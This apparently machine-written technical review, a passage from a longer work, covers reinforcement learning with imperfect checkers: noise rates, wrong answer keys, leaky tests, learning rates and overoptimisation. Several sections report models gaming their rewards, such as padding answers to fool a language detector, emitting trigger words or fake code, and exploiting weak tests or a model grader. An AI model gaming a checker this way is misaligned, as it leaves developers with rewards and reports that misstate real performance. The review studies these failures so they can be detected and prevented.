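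$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where t counts training steps. Only J can be negative on the right-hand side. If J is above zero, the wrong share shrinks towards nothing. If J is zero, there is no average direction and the policy drifts with sampling noise. If J is below zero, wrong outputs take over. The equation also implies that training moves slowly on prompts the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

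How fast the last errors disappear depends on the false negative rate (FNR = 1 − TPR). If the checker rejects some correct outputs, σ settles at σ₀ = √(FNR(1 − FNR)) and the wrong share falls as σ₀/(ηJt). If it never rejects a correct output, σ shrinks along with w, and the wrong share falls faster, as 4/(η²Jt²). To cut the wrong share from 1% to 0.1%, total training time must grow by a factor of 10 in the first case and about 3.2 in the second.

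For any J above zero, though, the share of wrong answers eventually falls to zero. The paper calls this "rate, not fate" because random errors change how long training takes but not its final result. As a rule of thumb, it suggests J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

### What happened in the code-generation runs

To test the equation, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, running the real tests on its outputs and then flipping the verdicts at random with chosen probabilities. They trained for 1,410 steps with groups of eight outputs and no KL penalty, and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

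| FPR | FNR | J | Predicted starting speed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.61 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.08 | 0.2% |

The speeds are relative to the clean checker. They come from applying the derivation above to groups of eight, assuming every prompt starts at 12.8% accuracy. This approximation is crude, but it puts the runs in the right order.

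It also explains why false positives did more harm than false negatives in the two runs with J = 0.3. When most outputs are wrong, an FPR of 0.7 lets many wrong outputs pass in each group, so σ is large and dividing by it shrinks the advantages. *Rate or Fate?* instead links the difference to the late-time rates, but by those rates the run without false negatives should finish faster, and it did worse.

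The equation fits the last row poorly. It predicts a slow decline at J = −0.1, but the model lost nearly all its ability. The researchers suspect that a failing model writes answers over the length limit, that the training software scores these answers as zero, and that the extra rejections lower J further.

The experiment supports the claim about which way training moves the model better than the claim about where the model ends up. Every curve with J above zero was still rising when training stopped, so these runs don't show where the noisy ones would have ended. With a fixed training budget, a run that improves more slowly produces a worse model.

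With a KL penalty, J also affects the accuracy that training converges to. Ignoring GRPO's division by σ, the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of a correct output by e^{J/β}. If the policy starts at 40% correct and β is 0.5, the optimum is 83% correct with a clean checker and 60% with J = 0.4. At the β of 0.04 that DeepSeek used for DeepSeekMath, both multipliers exceed 20,000, so the number of training steps probably limits accuracy more than the penalty does.

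### Filtering multiplies the odds

The rule is even simpler for loops that keep the accepted outputs and retrain on them. If the share of correct outputs is a, then the kept set contains correct and wrong outputs in the ratio a·TPR to (1 − a)·FPR. A model that reproduces the kept set exactly has

$$\text{new odds of a correct output}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The ratio is above 1 exactly when J is above 0, so both methods move accuracy in the same direction, but at different speeds. Of the two checkers with J = 0.3, the one with an FPR of 0.7 raises accuracy from 12.8% to 17.3% in one round and to 84% after ten. The one with an FNR of 0.7 accepts no wrong outputs, so a single round would raise accuracy from 12.8% to 100%, but it keeps only 3.8% of the outputs. Collecting a thousand training examples with it would take about 26,000 samples, compared with about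 1,350 for the other checker.

False negatives therefore mainly mean that a filtering loop needs more samples, as long as the checker rejects correct outputs at random. J understates how useful a strict checker is to a developer with plenty of compute.

### A checker that always accepts one kind of error

All of this assumes that the checker accepts every wrong output equally often. Suppose instead that 40% of the policy's outputs are correct, and the checker accepts 80% of those. Another 50% are ordinary errors, which it accepts 20% of the time. The remaining 10% are errors it always accepts, perhaps because they contain something it misclassifies as a solution.

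The overall FPR is (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1)/0.6 = 0.33, so J is 0.47. This loop should be safe according to the equation above. Here is what repeated filtering does.

| Round | Correct | Ordinary errors | Always-accepted errors | Acceptance rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.82 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.86 | −0.17 |
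| 4 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.87 | −0.19 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.89 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.94 | −0.20 |

Accuracy peaks after two rounds and is below its starting value by the ninth, while the acceptance rate rises throughout. The checker still accepts each kind of output as often as it did at the start. J falls because filtering removes the errors the checker is good at catching, until nearly every remaining error is one it can't catch.

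Repeated filtering eventually gives all the probability to the kind of output the checker accepts at the highest rate. Correct outputs end up with that probability only if the checker accepts them at a higher rate than *every* kind of error the policy produces. In the early rounds, whether they gain probability depends on the average acceptance rate across errors, which is the rate used in J.

False negatives matter much more here than they do under random noise. If the checker accepted every correct output, it would accept correct outputs and always-accepted errors at the same rate, so their ratio would stay at 4 to 1 and accuracy would level off at 80%. If it rejects a fifth of the correct outputs, accuracy declines instead.

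*Rate or Fate?* analyses policies with many kinds of correct and wrong outputs. The most common correct kind displaces the other correct kinds, the shares of the wrong kinds even out, and the total wrong share still falls whenever J is positive. But the derivation assumes that all wrong kinds earn the same average reward, so it doesn't cover this example. The paper also allows the error rates to vary over time, though its experiments held them fixed. When the rates vary, J shows only whether the wrong share is currently rising or falling.

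In this example, GRPO would reach the same result as filtering, though at a different speed, because the errors that the checker always accepts receive an above-average reward for as long as the policy produces anything else.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied checker errors experimentally in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model to add and subtract decimals, using a variant of GRPO for 500 steps. With an error-free checker, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then introduced specific faults into the checker.

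Randomly flipping the checker's verdicts only delayed learning, as did most systematic false negatives. One checker rejected any answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen got around this by learning to answer in Chinese, and OLMo by padding its responses with repeated English words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

False positives that followed a pattern did lasting damage. When the checker accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every output then earned the same reward, which left the model little to learn from, and training stalled. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halved the range and so lowered the initial false positive rate, but the outcome was worse, particularly for OLMo. A checker that starts with fewer errors can therefore do more harm.

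The "Certainly" plateau described earlier comes from the same experiments. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model learned to write Python-like code that it could not run, followed by an arbitrary number.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured a trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage, under a perfect checker, of the outputs that contain it. Among the three-token phrases they tested as triggers, common ones led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because training on correct answers made them even rarer.

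The three-type example can't reproduce the "python" collapse because it treats every kind of output as equally easy to learn. In practice, a policy can learn a trigger word once and use it on every prompt, whereas improving at arithmetic takes many steps.

Because of the same distinction, a developer auditing a checker should examine the wrong outputs that pass as well as estimate J. In the three-type example, 200 labelled outputs would put J at about 0.47 with a standard error of 0.06, which looks very safe, but about half of the roughly 40 wrong outputs that passed would share a feature. After finding that feature, the developer can generate more wrong outputs with it, run the checker on them, and compare the acceptance rate with the TPR. If the checker accepts them more often than it accepts correct answers, a positive J offers little protection over many rounds.

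### Leaky tests on real programming tasks

Natural faults in a checker may be harder to exploit than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested this in a preregistered experiment, with the design and main criteria fixed before the results existed. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 Python tasks from MBPP, a standard set of short programming problems. In one condition, programs were rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, they had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps.

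Rewards were 8.37 points higher under the original tests than under the stricter ones, but the two conditions performed almost equally well on held-out problems. The stricter condition scored 0.20 points higher on those problems, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75, well within the preregistered margin of 1.5.

The undeserved reward was concentrated in a minority of tasks. On the 77 training tasks that an audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The audit requires no training. It samples 16 programs per task from the starting model and counts how many of those that pass the original tests fail the stricter ones. This leakiness score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with how the undeserved reward was later distributed across tasks. Gupta and Joshi note that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half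 of the undeserved reward.

In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was a false positive, so all the positive advantage in those groups reinforced wrong programs. Even so, false positives' share of the reward didn't grow during training, or when training was continued to twice the length. At the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another, so the policy hadn't converged on a single exploit.

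This fits the tie in the three-type example. A wrong program that passes weak tests gets the same reward as a correct one, so neither is reinforced more than the other. The leaks also differ from task to task, so the policy has no trick it can reuse. The result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short runs, and a stronger policy might find a more general trick. Training on the weaker tests may also have done some local damage. On held-out tasks with leaky original tests, the model trained on the stricter tests finished 1.6 points ahead, though five tasks accounted for 60% of that gap and the result did not replicate cleanly in two other model families.

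### Wrong answer keys

In mathematics, the checker may compare answers perfectly but use a wrong answer key. This makes J misleading in another way, because a wrong key affects every output on its prompt. The checker rejects all correct answers to that prompt and accepts one particular wrong answer, so J is negative there. If 30% of a dataset's keys are wrong, the model is trained toward correct answers on some prompts and wrong answers on others, and the outcome depends on which lessons carry over to new problems.

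Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced between 0 and 90% of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, usually with 2,048 prompts. With up to 30% of the labels corrupted, most results stayed close to those with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama models in those subjects and Qwen models on graph puzzles got worse once half were wrong.

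Llama's training reward in mathematics was nearly the same at every noise level, which suggests that it was memorising answers, right or wrong. It also memorised quickly, nearing its maximum reward after 55 steps on a training set of eight problems, whereas a mathematics-specialised Qwen model took 302 steps. According to a language model used as a judge, Llama's reasoning often didn't support its correct answers.

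Rahman and colleagues could largely fix this before reinforcement learning began. They took the base version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. It could then learn with 70% of the labels wrong. The same recipe with final solutions in place of worked reasoning helped only modestly. (They also tried rewards based on the model's own agreement or confidence, which mostly failed in longer runs.)

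Zhu and Kang (2026) take a harsher view of label noise in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They rechecked a dataset of supposedly incorrect labels from an earlier experiment and removed 16.4% of it, mostly because the "wrong" answers were right. After training on the remaining 12,769 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than it did after training on clean labels, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

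The damage grew steadily with the noise, from 1.5 points at 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points at 100%. So the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A loss of a point or two at low noise would look "close to clean" on most training curves, and Rahman and colleagues' most noise-tolerant case was also Qwen on mathematics. A developer may well find it worthwhile to clean a dataset to avoid losing 1.5 points.

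Human errors did more harm. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries and found that 372 needed correcting. Training on the original version gave accuracies 5 to 12% lower than training on the corrected one, across five base models.

Random answer keys were the worst, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy, depending on the benchmark. A random number almost never matches the correct answer, so J is slightly negative. GRPO also gives a very large advantage to the rare response that matches the random key by chance.

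How noise is spread within a group also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered validation reward by less than 2 points, whereas flipping 10% of rewards individually lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that flipping a whole group preserves ties. If every output in a group is correct and the checker rejects them all, the model isn't updated, but if it rejects only one, that correct answer is penalised heavily.

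Tolerance also varies between models in ways that J doesn't predict. Gupta and Joshi summarise work by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where the average J is still 0.4.

### Correcting the update for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, there is a standard way to remove the bias from random errors. Replace each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

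$$\hat r=\frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

The average corrected reward is then 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones, but the correction increases variance. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, J is 0.1, so each acceptance counts as 5.5 and each rejection as −4.5. It takes many samples for the average to settle near the correct value.

In GRPO, correcting the raw rewards would have no effect, because the normalisation undoes any shift or rescaling. The correction has to come after the normalisation, and even then it amounts to a change in the learning rate, as Egashira and colleagues remark of one such method.

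Gupta and Joshi describe two corrections that Cai and colleagues proposed in 2025. The backward correction requires the checker's false positive and false negative rates, and it becomes noisy as J shrinks. The forward correction requires only the false negative rate. A developer can estimate this during training by sending about 10% of the rejected outputs to a small second verifier. In a test where the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains were smaller, at 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues used a related method, estimating their reward models' error rates from labelled examples, and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

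These methods don't help with errors that depend on the question. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates and still saw no significant benefit when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes. With half the labels wrong, the forward correction and four other modified algorithms performed about as well as plain GRPO, and more than 3 points below GRPO with clean labels.

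Correcting the rewards with the overall error rates wouldn't fix the three-type example either. The average corrected reward would be 1 for a correct output, −0.29 for an ordinary error and 1.43 for an always-accepted error. The always-accepted error would still earn the most, because a single pair of error rates can rescale the rewards but can't change their order. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either of these methods on an error that the policy can learn to exploit.

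### When a useless reward seems to work

The equation predicts no systematic change at J = 0, which is hard to reconcile with the 21.4-point gain from random rewards described earlier. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that gain in *Spurious Rewards* for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, along with gains of 24.1 points from incorrect labels and 13.8 from rewarding the answer format alone. Zhu and Kang later found the incorrect labels to be partly right, but that can't explain the gain from random rewards.

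Shao and colleagues' own explanation starts with clipping, GRPO's limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability, commonly to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping restricts increases more for rare tokens than for common ones, so the model gradually becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output it already favoured. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these include reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to correlate with correct answers.

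Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, according to work that Gupta and Joshi review. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that neither account is enough. They found that clipping under random rewards makes outputs more predictable, but that greater predictability alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also argue that random rewards can help uncontaminated models. More recently, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens and trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards. The outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt still contained the instructions to solve a maths problem.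 The paper's explanation is that the prompt elicits useful behaviour the model already has, and that some of the random updates then reinforce it.

Although the cause is unsettled, the practical consequence is clear enough. A higher benchmark score after training doesn't show that the checker was informative, so a developer needs comparison runs:

- **The same training with random rewards.** For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained with correct rewards are then left for the answer key to explain.
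- **A reward for format alone.** This shows how much of the gain comes from putting answers where the checker can find them.
- **The untrained model with several different prompts.** In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, a meaningless prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over its default prompt, with no training at all.
- **A benchmark newer than the model.** The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025.
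- **A second model family.** Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so most published estimates of how much checker error is tolerable come from the family in which useless rewards look most useful.

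## Setting the learning rate

The equation in *Rate or Fate?* treats training as a smooth flow, so the learning rate changes only how quickly the policy reaches its destination. Real training moves in finite steps, and a long enough step can lower the success rate even if it starts in a good direction. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, worked out how long a step can safely be. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.)

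They write one update of the model's parameters θ as

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta_k v_k,\qquad \|v_k\|\le 1$$

where v is the direction of the update and η is the length of the step. This length isn't quite the learning rate in a configuration file. In plain gradient ascent it is the learning rate times the length of the gradient, and the widely used optimiser Adam also rescales each parameter's update.

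For any output y, the vector ∇log π(y|x) points in the direction that raises y's log-probability fastest. Let g⁺ be the average of this vector over the policy's correct outputs, and g⁻ its average over the wrong ones. The difference g⁺ − g⁻ is the *gradient gap*. If p is the success rate, the policy gradient on the true reward equals p(1 − p)(g⁺ − g⁻), so the two point the same way. The *gap alignment* of an update measures how well its direction agrees with the gradient gap:

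$$a=v\cdot(g^+-g^-)$$

If a is positive, a short enough step along v raises the success rate. Suk and Duan's main inequality puts a limit on "short enough":

$$\left|\,\Delta\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-a\eta\,\right|\le C\eta^2,\qquad C=L+8G^2$$

G bounds the length of ∇log π, and L bounds how fast that vector changes as the parameters move. The inequality requires η ≤ 1/(2√L). The log-odds of success therefore rise by aη, to within Cη².

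If every step satisfies η ≤ a/(2C), each step raises the log-odds by at least aη/2, and the success rate approaches 100% as long as the sum of aη over the run grows without limit. If that sum stays bounded and the sum of the squared step lengths is small enough, the success rate stalls. This can happen because the learning rate decays too quickly or because the updates lose their alignment. For example, a policy that starts at a 20% success rate and can gain at most 2 in log-odds over the whole run will never exceed 65%.

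### How a good direction can end in collapse

Suk and Duan also prove that a policy's success rate can fall at every step and tend to zero even when every update has an alignment of at least a. In the problem they construct, this happens for constant step lengths between 60a/(L + G²) and 1/(2√(L + G²)).

The cause is the variety among wrong outputs. In a model whose logits are linear in its parameters, as in their construction, the change in log-odds to second order is

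$$\Delta\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\approx a\eta+\tfrac12\,(V^+-V^-)\,\eta^2$$

where V⁺ and V⁻ are the variances of v·∇log π(y) among correct and wrong outputs. A step makes some wrong outputs more likely and others less likely. Because probabilities respond exponentially, the wrong outputs that gain can gain more than the others lose, and over a long step this outweighs the benefit of the good direction. Suk and Duan think V⁻ is usually the larger variance in language models, since there are many ways to be wrong and only a few ways to be right.

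In a simplified version of their construction, a prompt has one correct answer with a logit of 0 and two wrong answers, X and Y, with logits of 0.5 and −0.5. The policy is right 30.7% of the time. An update lowers X's logit by 1, raises Y's by 1 and lowers the correct answer's by 0.1. Halfway through the update, X and Y are equally likely and the success rate has risen to 32.2%. By the end, X and Y have swapped logits and the success rate has fallen to 28.6%. The next update swaps them back and lowers the correct answer's logit by another 0.1. After 50 updates the policy is right about 0.3% of the time, although each update at first raised its success rate.

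The theorem shows only that collapse is possible. Suk and Duan chose the update directions by hand, and each one slightly lowers the correct answer's logit, whereas the true policy gradient in this model would always raise it. Their abstract describes a sharp threshold, but with the theorems' constants, the shortest step covered by the collapse theorem is 540 to 960 times the longest step covered by the convergence theorem.

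### A weaker proxy calls for a shorter step

The inequality holds for any update direction, including one computed from a proxy reward. Suk and Duan analyse training on correct rewards, so what follows is an inference from their theorem. Let p still be the true success rate and let v come from the proxy. One step is then guaranteed to change the log-odds of true success by at least

$$a\eta-C\eta^2$$

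This guarantee is greatest at a learning rate of η = a/(2C), where it equals a²/(4C), and it falls to zero at η = a/C. With C = 10 and an alignment of a = 0.2, the greatest guarantee is 0.001, at η = 0.01. If the alignment is 0.1, the guarantee at that learning rate is zero, and the greatest guarantee is 0.00025, at η = 0.005.

| Step length η | Guaranteed change, a = 0.2 | Guaranteed change, a = 0.1 |
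|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.00075 | 0.00025 |
| 0.01 | 0.00100 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0 | −0.00200 |

Halving the alignment halves the best step length, from 0.01 to 0.005, and cuts the best guaranteed gain per step to a quarter. Going from 20% to 50% success takes at most about 1,390 steps at the original alignment and 5,550 at half of it, if the alignment stays constant during training. If a developer keeps the step length at 0.01 after the alignment halves, improvement is no longer guaranteed. If the alignment is negative, no step length guarantees a gain.

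These are worst-case figures, and actual gains can be much larger. Nobody knows C for a large language model, so the formula can't supply a learning rate. The proportions are more useful, because they show that the safe step length shrinks as alignment falls. Alignment can decline during a run, as the covariance between the true and proxy rewards did in the A/B/C example, so a step length that was safe at the start may become too long.

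Random checker errors shrink the average policy gradient by a factor of J without changing its direction, so plain gradient ascent automatically takes shorter steps, though Adam's rescaling can undo this. Systematic errors turn the gradient towards the outputs the checker overrates, which usually lowers the alignment.

### Long responses and high success rates

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so one parameter change can affect a long response much more than a short one. Suk and Duan's token-level theorem limits the safe step to roughly a(1 − p)/T, up to a constant, where T is the typical response length. If responses grow from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens with the same alignment, the safe step falls by a factor of ten. Standard GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, which gives the required 1/T scaling. Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes this division and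 the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, needs a lower learning rate as responses get longer.

GRPO has a different problem at high success rates, where its step can exceed the safe limit. Its step is proportional to a√(p(1 − p))/T, so the ratio of its step to the safe step grows as √(p/(1 − p)), the square root of the odds of success. This ratio is twice as large at 80% success as at 50%, 3 times as large at 90% and about 10 times as large at 99%. The success rate at which GRPO begins to overshoot depends on the learning rate. If the step is a third of the limit at 50% success, it passes the limit at 90%. Halving the learning rate quadruples the odds at which the step passes the limit, raising that success rate to about 97%. Suk and Duan suggest that this overshoot may be why some runs level off below 100%, but they haven't tested it directly.

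Their simulations show uneven progress across prompts. They trained a policy to choose among 100 actions in varying contexts, using one context per update and a step size of 0.1, then evaluated it on 500 contexts. Performance improved quickly on some contexts, but on others it didn't improve or collapsed towards zero and didn't recover. Contexts whose alignment stayed close to that of the training contexts converged faster. An average learning rate can therefore suit most prompts but still be too high for some.

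Suk and Duan also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three mathematics datasets. Accuracy rose with the running total of estimated alignment multiplied by step length, as the theory predicts. But each run used a single learning rate and rewarded answers that matched the reference, so these experiments don't test the collapse threshold or the effect of a deliberately flawed proxy.

### Sampling noise and proxy bias

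The gradient estimated from a training batch can be wrong because of sampling noise or because the proxy reward is biased. Errors from noise partly cancel across batches because their directions vary, but errors from bias point the same way in every batch.

Suppose training covers a total distance D = nη in n steps, and the noise in each gradient estimate has a standard deviation of s/√B for a batch of B samples. If the noise is independent between steps, its accumulated effect is

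$$\eta\,\frac{s}{\sqrt B}\,\sqrt n=s\sqrt{\frac{\eta D}{B}}$$

Cutting the learning rate to a quarter and taking four times as many steps halves the accumulated noise. Quadrupling the batch size at the original learning rate also halves it, and both changes require four times as many samples. A constant bias b in the gradient contributes bD, which doesn't depend on η or B.

More samples per prompt also reduce noise, though they don't reduce the noise that comes from which prompts are in the batch. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, derived the exact variance of a family of gradient estimates. For plain policy gradient without a baseline, using N samples of one prompt, it comes to

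$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\|\mu\|^2+p\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{N}$$

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of ∇log π over successful outputs. The μ term comes from the random number of successes and the Σ term from differences among the successful outputs. Going from 8 to 32 samples divides the variance by four. With a faulty checker, however, "successful" means accepted, so μ includes the wrong outputs that pass. Extra samples only estimate that faulty average more precisely.

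Noise limits the learning rate most when good and bad options earn nearly the same reward. For a learner choosing repeatedly among k actions with noisy rewards, Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves that the total loss grows only slowly with the number of rounds n if

$$\eta\le\frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(nk)}$$

Δmin and Δmax are the smallest and largest gaps in average reward between the best action and a worse one. Halving only the smallest gap cuts the guaranteed rate to a quarter. Random checker errors multiply every gap by J, so J = 0.5 halves the guaranteed rate. The squared dependence appears unavoidable. In a continuous-time version of the problem, Lattimore showed that a learning rate equal to a large enough multiple of Δmin² can make the loss grow in proportion to the length of the run.

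Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Small steps no more* that, given unlimited time, the same kind of learner converges to the best action at any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward. In their four-action simulation, all ten runs converged quickly at learning rates of 1 and 10. At a rate of 100, one of the ten runs was still stuck on a bad action after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were. A high learning rate can commit the policy to an early lucky choice, after which the policy may almost never sample anything else.

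With a proxy, this convergence guarantee is bad for the developer, because "best" means the highest average *proxy* reward. In the A/B/C example, the policy would end up at C, the output the developer hates, at any constant learning rate, and a lower rate would only delay this. Under exact reweighting, the true reward peaks at b = 1.24, which is about 124 steps at 0.01 per step and 1,240 at 0.001. The peak is equally high in both cases, but the slower run gives the developer more chances to notice it and stop.

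### What happens when researchers vary the rate

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found that the learning rate can affect the result of training as well as its timing. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on single-digit multiplication, using a checker that accepted the correct answer and certain wrong ones. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could compute every probability exactly, and their main experiments have no sampling noise.

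When the checker accepted a particular wrong answer on only one of the 64 prompts, such errors became rarer in all ten runs at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003, but more common in all ten at 0.01 and 0.03. At 0.01, accuracy fell from the starting model's 44.1% to 27.5%. The learning rate still had this effect when each prompt had its own parameters, so interference between prompts can't be the whole explanation.

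This is consistent with Suk and Duan's claim that step length alone can turn improvement into collapse. The checker here gave the same reward to correct answers and to the wrong answers it accepted, so many different policies can earn full reward, and the path of training determines which one the model reaches. When the proxy scores a wrong output strictly higher than correct ones, as with C, the policy the model eventually reaches no longer depends on the learning rate in the same way. This difference is why the result only seems to contradict the claim that a lower rate just delays harm.

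Even with a very small learning rate, training can degrade a model when the reward scores correct and wrong outputs equally. Li and colleagues show that when two outputs for a prompt with its own parameters earn the same reward, the more probable one pulls further ahead under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, at a rate proportional to the difference in their probabilities. This may help explain a result in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), where accepted wrong outputs outnumbered correct ones from the start. After GRPO training on only 320 sampled responses, acceptance had risen from 69.5% to 99.4% and correctness had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. The paper's theory predicts such harm under exact gradient flow, which cannot overshoot, so the result can be explained without an oversized step.

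Extra samples can also make the harm appear sooner. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming tasks with exploitable tests and recorded when at least half the outputs used the exploit. Changing the learning rate shifted that point, and taking more samples per prompt made it come sooner. Extra samples reduce noise, which lets the policy follow a biased reward more efficiently, and they are also more likely to include a rare exploit.

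Researchers can easily mistake a slower algorithm for a safer one. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, resisted a flawed reward better than RLOO, a related method that doesn't. The paper's explanation is that this division weakens extreme rewards and so slows both learning and exploitation. Zheng warns that comparing training objectives at the same nominal learning rate confuses the effect of the objective with the effect of update size, and recommends comparing them at equal update length. Comparing GRPO and RLOO this way would show how much of GRPO's advantage is only a delay in exploitation.

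The step can also lengthen during a run even when the learning rate is fixed. In an experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a small model learned to exploit a language model grading its mathematics, and the gradient grew as the true reward collapsed. Plain gradient ascent would therefore take its longest steps when the proxy had become least reliable. The researchers prevented the collapse by penalising the squared length of the gradient, which steers training towards regions where the proxy reward changes slowly. Capping the gradient's length would shorten the step but leave its direction unchanged. The researchers' theoretical argument assumes that the true reward varies smoothly, and it doesn't cover broad regions where the proxy is consistently wrong.

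Li and colleagues' selection rule is a sensible default for a developer without true labels. They tried several learning rates and took the lowest one whose final checker reward was within 0.001 of the best. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every prompt, three learning rates qualified. The rule selected a learning rate of 0.001, at which the average share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose by 3 percentage points over the starting model. At 0.003, it rose by 60 points, with almost the same checker reward. In one of the ten runs at the selected rate, 56% of rewarded answers were wrong by the end, so a single good run is weak evidence that a learning rate is safe.

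## Deciding how far to optimise before stopping

A lower learning rate gives the developer more chances to stop a run, but the right time to stop depends on how the true reward changes as the policy moves away from its starting point.

### The measured curve

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect reward. In place of human judges they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it and used most of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

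The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the slope to zero shows that the best-of-N gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and that the reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = e^{α/β − 1}, where it equals βd. The formulas also give the gain at other distances as a share of the peak.

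| KL divergence relative to the peak | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Stopping at a quarter of the divergence at which performance peaks still captures most of the gain, but going to four times the peak divergence with best-of-N loses all of it.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold for very small d.

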